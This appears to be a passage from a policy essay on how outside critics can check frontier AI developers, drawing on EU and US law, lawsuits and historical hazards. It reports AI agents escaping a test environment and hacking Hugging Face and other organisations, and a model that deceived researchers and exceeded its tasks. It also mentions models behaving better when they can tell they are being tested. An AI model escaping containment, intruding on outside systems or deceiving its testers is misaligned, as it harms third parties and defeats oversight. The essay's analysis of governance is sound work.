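The first test of these powers concerns two incidents in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model broke into the systems of three outside organisations. Both developers voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and formally requested more, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to investigate both companies formally, perhaps within weeks. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, because it exempts research and both incidents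 happened during testing.

A campaign group has no formal part in such a case. Anyone can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* to complain about AI systems that the AI Office supervises, but not about breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of model developers. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) covers those articles, but it is open only to companies that build their own AI systems on somebody else's model. To complain about such a breach, a watchdog would need to work with one of those companies or build such a system itself.

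The company under investigation has much better rights. It gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings and can see the documents they are based on. A downstream company whose complaint started the case may give its views before the Commission drops it.

Critics may do better by persuading the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts that the Commission appointed in June 2026. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that a simple majority of the panel can formally alert the AI Office to a dangerous model. A third of its members can ask for a developer's documents, though the AI Office may refuse. According to the European Commission, most members are academics and a few work for civil society groups. Like the presidential advisers of the 1960s, they must keep what they learn confidential. But the panel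 publishes its opinions and recommendations, which makes it harder for officials to misreport them.

Outsiders can also comment when the Commission writes its rules. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* covers the consultation on the procedures described above. In that consultation, CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argued that the Commission had no authority to order emergency measures against a model. The Commission kept the measures, so industry does not always win at this stage.

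### California and New York

Two American states have passed laws that make the largest developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
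| Who can sue a developer for breaking the safety rules | State attorney general | State attorney general |

California also lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Critics cannot read the companies' own incident reports, which the law exempts from public records requests. The companies also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. From 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary of incidents each year.

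SB 53 helps critics most by making a developer's published safety framework binding. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its framework promised. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, but it replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The Midas Project could make its argument because the framework and the risk rating were both public, but only the attorney general could take the case to court.

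State laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order meant to override or penalise state AI rules that he considers burdensome. The law firm DWT (2025) expected the states to fight any concrete steps.

### A licensing system without hearings

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework that would let the government examine powerful models before release. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary "in name only". Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of one of its models at the government's request.

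A nuclear reactor's neighbours can read the safety rules and ask for a hearing, but nobody outside the government and a few companies has been able to read the AI framework. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objects that the order relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking, which includes public comment. Even developers have few rights. Officials will share test results with them only "as appropriate", and WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, notes that a developer has limited ability to dispute a finding that the framework covers its model.

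Private access has had more influence than any hearing. In May, Trump called off the signing of the order about three hours before the ceremony. According to Lawfare, his former AI adviser David Sacks had called him that morning and reportedly passed on industry fears that a voluntary system would turn into licensing. Trump signed an order the next month, so the call may only have delayed or softened it.

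In August, White House officials went through their finished framework for evaluating AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but would not publish it, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. More than 25 organisations from the left and the right wrote to ask for its release. Officials had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

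Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, tried the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It filed its request on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It sought the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the system (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). Its *Complaint* (2026) describes the framework as the rules for "the most consequential technology of this era".

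On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index that came with the refusal. One record is the framework itself, which is seven pages and dated 31 July. The government withheld it under exemptions for classified information, secrets that other laws protect, and internal deliberations. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* points out that the two sides had reached an agreement in September.

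The lawsuit got an answer within 12 weeks, while a simple request to the Education Department took 171 days on average in 2025, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*. But the answer was a refusal, which is little help to a critic who wants to know what the government tests for. Congress could require independent audits and more disclosure by passing the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a bill described in Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

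### Lawsuits, discovery and leaks

The best-known injury suits concern teenagers who died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued Character.AI and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son. Character.AI argued that its chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept that argument at that stage and let most of the case go ahead, including claims that the chatbot was a defective product. That November Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle. They did not disclose the terms, whereas Minnesota's tobacco settlement had made millions of pages of industry documents public.

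The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They already had his conversations with ChatGPT, so they could quote its output before discovery began. In their complaint, they counted 377 messages that OpenAI's own software had flagged for self-harm. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use. The company introduced parental controls about a month after the suit, which suggests the case at least hurried the change.

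The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 60 specialists, records a suggestion that the government rely on existing corporate and tort law to influence AI companies. But tort law, under which injured people claim damages, offers little against a catastrophe that has not yet happened.

Discovery in lawsuits about other matters has already revealed things that system cards leave out. Authors who sued Anthropic for copyright infringement established that it had downloaded more than seven million pirated books. The judge ruled in June 2025 that training on books was lawful but that building a library of pirated copies was not, and the company settled for $1.5 billion. In Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, testified that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Sam Altman,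 the chief executive, of a pattern of lying. Watchdogs can use the testimony, even though Musk owns a rival developer and so is not an outside watchdog himself.

Leaks have also changed what companies do. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had told departing employees they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed agreements not to criticise it, much as Du Pont had threatened the pensions of its retired staff. OpenAI dropped the condition within days. SB 53 now forbids large developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger, but its main protection covers only staff responsible for handling safety risks. The EU runs an anonymous reporting tool for people who work with AI companies. Both measures help insiders, and outside critics benefit only if the information becomes public.

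### Data centres as the new missile sites

Local planning is the main exception to the lack of hearings. American councils and planning boards usually hold a public hearing before they approve a large project, and residents may speak whether or not they understand AI. Local opposition to data centers has grown quickly. *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) reports that local groups blocked or delayed as many projects in the first quarter of 2026 as in all of 2025. The number of groups had doubled to 833, in 49 states. For the second quarter, TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* gives 45 projects worth $68 billion. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that cancellations doubled in the third quarter, halting an estimated $64 billion of investment.

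The second-quarter figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the research firm 10a Labs that sends out weekly updates on political risks to data centres. They include projects that opponents only delayed as well as those they stopped, so they cannot be compared directly with a count of cancellations. A company that loses in one county may still build in another.

Residents oppose data centres mostly for local reasons. *Local Opposition Blocks $68 Billion in US AI Data Centers* (Mills, 2026) lists strained electricity grids, scarce water and competition for land. In January a lobbyist for Virginia's home builders told a hearing that data centres were outbidding housing developers in much of the north of the state. Google's data centres worldwide used about 7.7 billion gallons of water in 2024.

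The fight over Sentinel suggests how companies and governments may respond to opposition to data centres. The Army moved its missiles, and a developer can similarly offer to pay for power lines or use less water. South Dakota has already put new requirements on large data centres. Such concessions would not change how safe the AI models are. In the Sentinel fight, however, residents' local worries also drew national attention to missile defence. In Virginia, opposition to a proposed $3 billion project in Appomattox County began before the permit stage, when a company has less to lose by changing its plans.

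### What followed the scientists' statements

Leading AI researchers have repeatedly used their reputations to warn the public:

| Date | Statement | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | A letter asked developers to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months | No leading developer agreed to pause |
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and hundreds of others compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war | A US order on safety testing in October and an international summit in Britain in November |
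| August 2024 | Hinton, Bengio and others backed SB 1047, a Californian safety bill | The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it |
| October 2025 | Thousands of signatories called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | No country had enacted such a ban a year later |

The statement of May 2023 seems the most successful, but it is hard to say how much it caused. ChatGPT had already put AI on governments' agendas. Britain's prime minister had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before the statement appeared, and all three signed it, so it was partly the industry's own warning. The American order was also easy to undo, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

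The researchers' influence is easier to trace in California. After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. One of its leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed the bill. In June 2025 the group recommended more transparency and protection for whistleblowers. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, used the group's report to shape SB 53, which Newsom signed in September. Hinton and Bengio had helped to keep the subject under discussion, but the report had a more direct effect on the new law's content.

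Expert disagreement weakens the scientists' position, as it did when Edward Teller opposed a nuclear test ban. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, dismisses talk of extinction. Some scientists have responded by setting out the evidence in a form that governments can accept. In February 2026 Bengio and more than 100 other experts published the second *International AI Safety Report*, which about 30 countries backed but the United States did not endorse.

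Legislators still need this kind of help. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting that same month observed that policymakers often do not understand current models well enough to write precise rules. Congress depended just as much on physicists in 1945. But those physicists had built the bomb for the government and could leave for universities when the war ended, whereas many of the people who know frontier models best still work for the companies that sell them.

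## Whether AI's speed and concentration rule out an outside watchdog

Sceptics can grant that critics of AI have these levers and still doubt that they can use them in time. The sceptical argument has four premises:

1. Outsiders need time to gather evidence and persuade somebody to act, but developers replace their models every few months.
2. Outsiders need evidence of harm, but the AI catastrophes that people fear most have not happened.
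3. Outsiders need expertise, but many of the experts work for the developers.
4. Outsiders need a point of decision, such as a licence or a vote, but a company mostly decides for itself what to train.

If all four are true, people who want safer AI should probably work for a developer. Each is partly true, though the lack of time and the lack of a decision point are harder to overcome than the other two. Even Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts the point about time. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

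### How long earlier action took

In the older cases, it usually took years to get from the first strong evidence of a hazard to effective action:

| Hazard | First strong evidence | Action | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | Hospital studies, 1950 | Law requiring a warning on packets, 1965 | 15 years |
| DDT | Presidential advisers' call for a phase-out, 1963 | Federal ban, 1972 | 9 years |
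| Emergency cooling | Idaho tests, late 1970 | Interim criteria, June 1971 | 7 months |
| | | Final rule, December 1973 | 3 years |
| Vioxx | VIGOR trial, November 2000 | Label change, April 2002 | 17 months |
| | | Withdrawal by Merck, September 2004 | Nearly 4 years |
| Avandia | Meta-analysis, May 2007 | US restrictions, September 2010 | 3 years 4 months |

The starting dates are debatable. For example, German researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer by 1939, and counting from then would add 11 years to the first row.

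OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. It released at least four other models in between (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6), so the average gap was at most 2.6 months. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that two more models followed later that September and that OpenAI planned another for October. At one model every 2.6 months, OpenAI would have released about 15 models in the time it took to restrict Avandia, and about 70 between the hospital studies and the first cigarette warning.

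This comparison makes the critics' position look worse than it is, because a rule can cover many models. The cooling criteria applied to reactors that nobody had built yet, and after the Avandia dispute the FDA required heart-safety trials for new diabetes drugs. If successive AI models share a weakness, such as a tendency to exceed their instructions, critics can keep studying it after any one model is obsolete.

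Much of the delay also had causes other than gathering evidence. For years, official committees recommended phasing out DDT, but their advice was not binding. The Atomic Energy Commission, by contrast, already had authority over reactors and issued its interim criteria within months. The US government has already acted on AI before a model was fully on sale. In June 2026 it asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

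Even a few months may be too long. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Amodei (2026) worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, only the interim cooling criteria came quickly enough to be a useful precedent. Government laboratories and the press contributed more to those criteria than outside watchdogs did.

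Critics could start earlier, but they would have less evidence. Amodei thinks the 2023 call for a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to pausing research in 2023, but a poor reason to delay building institutions. Governments did not need a powerful model to fund independent testers or give them a legal right of access.

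AI tools may also help outsiders work faster. One person reading the 35 million pages from the Minnesota tobacco case, at two minutes a page, would need nearly 600 years of full-time work. AI agents could probably sort through them in days. But critics can only use such tools on documents they have, and the Cochrane team spent four years getting Roche's. Critics also rent their best tools from the companies they are watching, which often have stronger ones in house. The tools could also make bad analysis easier to produce, leading to more false alarms.

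### A small number of large targets

Only a few companies train frontier models, and they hold much of the computing power and expertise. This makes it hard for outsiders to see what they are doing, but it also gives outsiders fewer companies to watch. DDT had only one American manufacturer by 1972, and the 1998 tobacco settlement covered most of the US cigarette market with just four companies signing. By contrast, the FDA had to send reminders about missing trial results to more than 2,200 companies and researchers.

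The polygraph, or lie detector, shows how critics can fail when a technology has many users. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how American courts began rejecting polygraph evidence in the 1920s because scientists had not accepted the method, but employers used it anyway. A 1983 government report estimated that Americans outside the federal government took more than a million polygraph tests a year for hiring.

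AI is dispersed in some ways and concentrated in others. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, consider it much more dispersed than nuclear weapons. They note that many models just one generation behind the best are free to download, and that companies worldwide built 51 notable models in 2023, while governments built two. But they also report that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for building advanced models.

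A watchdog might slow the leading developers, but only until others caught up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Pressure on one company might therefore delay development by a few months, and a rule for all American companies might delay it by up to a year. A longer delay would probably require an agreement with China, where campaigners in Washington or Brussels have little influence.

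Like AI, missile defence was developed in secret by a few organisations and driven by fear of a rival. Half the Senate still voted to stop it, partly because the scientists' argument about decoys rested on public physics, which the Pentagon could not withhold. Critics of AI can similarly experiment on released models. But they have less opportunity to appeal to Congress over funding, as the missile critics could every year, because AI developers raise most of their money privately.

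Secrecy could become a bigger problem if governments treat frontier AI mainly as a national security matter. After the Second World War, the FBI and a congressional committee investigated members of the Federation of Atomic Scientists and smeared several of them with selective leaks. According to Issues in Science and Technology, officials often used national security as a pretext to deny the scientists' lawyers relevant information.

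The shortage of outside experts is less serious than it looks. Neither of the Union of Concerned Scientists' leaders at the cooling hearings was a reactor engineer, but they could question the government's specialists. AI also has some skilled independent testers, such as METR, which published an investigation of the Hugging Face incident on 26 August 2026, while the summer's events were still news.

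Above all, these testers lack a right to see inside the companies. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and the company has since begun working with some. His model is the bank supervisor who works alongside a bank's staff. He admitted that this was necessary because, although Anthropic's safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

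Embedded evaluators could learn far more than critics who rely on those reports. But until a law requires such access, Anthropic can presumably withdraw it. The evaluators may then have to choose between speaking out and keeping their access, as did the presidential science advisers, who stayed quiet to keep their positions.

### Evidence without a body count

Doll and Hill could count lung cancer deaths, but critics who warn of an AI catastrophe that has not happened have to argue from tests and models, as critics of nuclear reactors did. That history is not entirely encouraging, because the Union of Concerned Scientists greatly overestimated the risk of a reactor accident and the official estimate was very uncertain.

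AI is easier to study in one respect, because researchers can test the actual product thousands of times, while the Idaho researchers had to use a model core nine inches long. But even thousands of tests can miss a rare failure. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks. A tester who gives it 1,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). If customers give the model a million tasks a day, it will fail this way about 100 times a day. A model may also behave better when it can tell that it is being tested.

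People have sometimes acted on a hazard before it hurt anyone. In the mid-1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some worried that they might accidentally make a dangerous microbe. They called a voluntary halt to the riskiest experiments and drafted safety rules, which became the basis of federal guidelines in June 1976. The evening the guidelines came out, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, opened a public hearing on the research. A local review board then met twice a week through the autumn, and Harvard and MIT scientists had to explain their plans to non-specialists. In February 1977 the city adopted rules stricter than the federal ones, with regular laboratory inspections.

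Residents of Cambridge got binding rules on a new technology in about eight months, although no deaths had been linked to it and most of the experts opposed them. The research continued, and Cambridge became a centre of the biotechnology industry. However, the city could threaten to ban the work within its limits, and the scientists themselves had raised the alarm. A town that refuses an AI data centre has much less control, because the developer can train the same model somewhere else.

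An accident that kills nobody can also change policy. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, cites an analysis that associates the Three Mile Island accident with a 72 per cent fall in reactor construction worldwide. The accident cannot explain the whole fall, because American reactor orders had nearly stopped before it, but it did lead to stricter regulation. The Hugging Face incident hurt no one, yet Amodei gives it as one of his two main reasons for wanting to slow down. The other is that AI systems are increasingly helping to build their successors.

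A catastrophe also doesn't guarantee a quick response. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich points out in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the first international nuclear authority took more than a decade to create. She considers it too simple to say, as people often do, that governments agreed to control nuclear technology because of Hiroshima.

### The case for working inside

Anthropic's founders chose to build frontier models themselves. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger from AI depends heavily on how its builders train, test and guard it, so a careful company can reduce the danger. He also expects such a company to improve the rest of the industry, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy its published safety methods, and they have to match its practices to hire the same people. When recruits choose Anthropic because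 of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations.

This is a plausible way to influence a rival, and few outside watchdogs have a comparable one. But the evidence is Amodei's own account, and nobody can observe how the AI industry would have developed without Anthropic.

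Amodei concedes that leading the field also speeds it up. He says the approach works best for those in the lead, though it still works to some extent for those who are behind. He rejects stopping because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes it can be made safe.

Critics doubt that the bargain is a good one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even its best safety practices are inadequate. He also finds that the company sometimes accepts short-term setbacks for its principles, but not always. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review by the political scientist Sophia Hatz, describes a mathematical model by Stafford and colleagues in which spending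 on safety can increase the overall risk, because competitors who feel safer release less mature systems sooner. In the model, the danger is greatest when competitors are closely matched. Whether this happens in practice depends on how much safer the spending makes each system.

Insiders also work for companies that need to sell something. Even a chief executive who wants to slow down may fear losing customers to a rival who doesn't. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises OpenAI's argument that a developer holding back alone can fall behind, which is why the company wants common rules. Amodei has also asked for legislation, including giving the government power to block dangerous models, even ones a company uses only internally.

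Such a law would give outsiders the decision point they now lack, but it would help them much more if they could submit evidence before the decision. Amodei wants a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent secret and arbitrary judgements. The cooling hearings show what critics can do with such a process when they have a right to take part.

### Two decisions to hold back

Two decisions in late 2026 offer some evidence of what insiders can achieve. The first came on 18 August, when OpenAI said it was pausing frontier training and moving resources to safety, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early signs that its upcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Constantin (2026),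 in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra a few weeks later.

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned. In tests the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns.

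This is good evidence for working inside. Outsiders did not have the model, so they could not have tested it, and the people who found the problem could stop the release before customers used it. However, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and still had a new product to sell, so the decision is weaker evidence of what the company would do if holding back a release meant falling behind.

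On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and he said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

Outside forecasters thought the delay would make little difference. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. He suspects this is slightly too low. He estimates that another of the company's experiments, a 14-day wait before it uses each new model for AI research, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up. These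 figures are rough because they come from a model of a process nobody has seen. But they suggest that a company can make a large sacrifice and still give the public very little extra time.

There was plenty of outside pressure, and it may have contributed. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) links OpenAI's more cautious mood in early September to viral warnings from former researchers, resignations and disclosures about its agents. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) describes the companies' leaders as joining a call that was already gaining support. OpenAI shelved its model the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

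The timing is suggestive, but Amenta and colleagues require evidence that challengers changed somebody's plans. OpenAI's plans did change, but the documented causes are an accident and the company's own tests. Many of the loudest critics were former employees, who knew what to warn about because they had worked inside. Outside pressure probably made it more embarrassing to release a model with known faults. Whether it was decisive may not be known until a lawsuit brings out the companies' internal messages, as happened with tobacco.

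### How far to trust the comparison

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The differences they list include AI's speed, the dominance of private companies, the difficulty of monitoring software, and the lack of shared alarm like that which followed Hiroshima. She argues that the comparison can be useful even if AI doesn't closely resemble the bomb, because it gives people precise terms for describing a rivalry, shows them which policies failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

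It is harder to use precedents to predict how much influence outside watchdogs will have. History cannot be rerun without the critics, and nuclear weapons are a single case with a possibly biased record. Hatz also suggests that AI may be changing faster than researchers can work out which precedent fits it. Comparing several industries reduces the reliance on a single case, but all the industries here moved more slowly than AI, so their timetables are the least reliable part of the comparison.

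Precedents can also mislead about which actions are safe. In 1939 Leo Szilard urged physicists to stop publishing research on nuclear fission to keep the knowledge from spreading, and some journals later held papers back. Soviet physicists noticed the missing papers, took their absence as confirmation that a bomb was possible, and pressed Moscow harder to take the possibility seriously. A developer that visibly holds back a model could send its rivals the same message.

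Lessons about incentives are more likely to carry over to AI. Tobacco companies, drug makers and the Atomic Energy Commission all withheld or played down unwelcome findings about their products and plans, although they differed in almost every other way. AI developers have the same reason to do so, however quickly they work.
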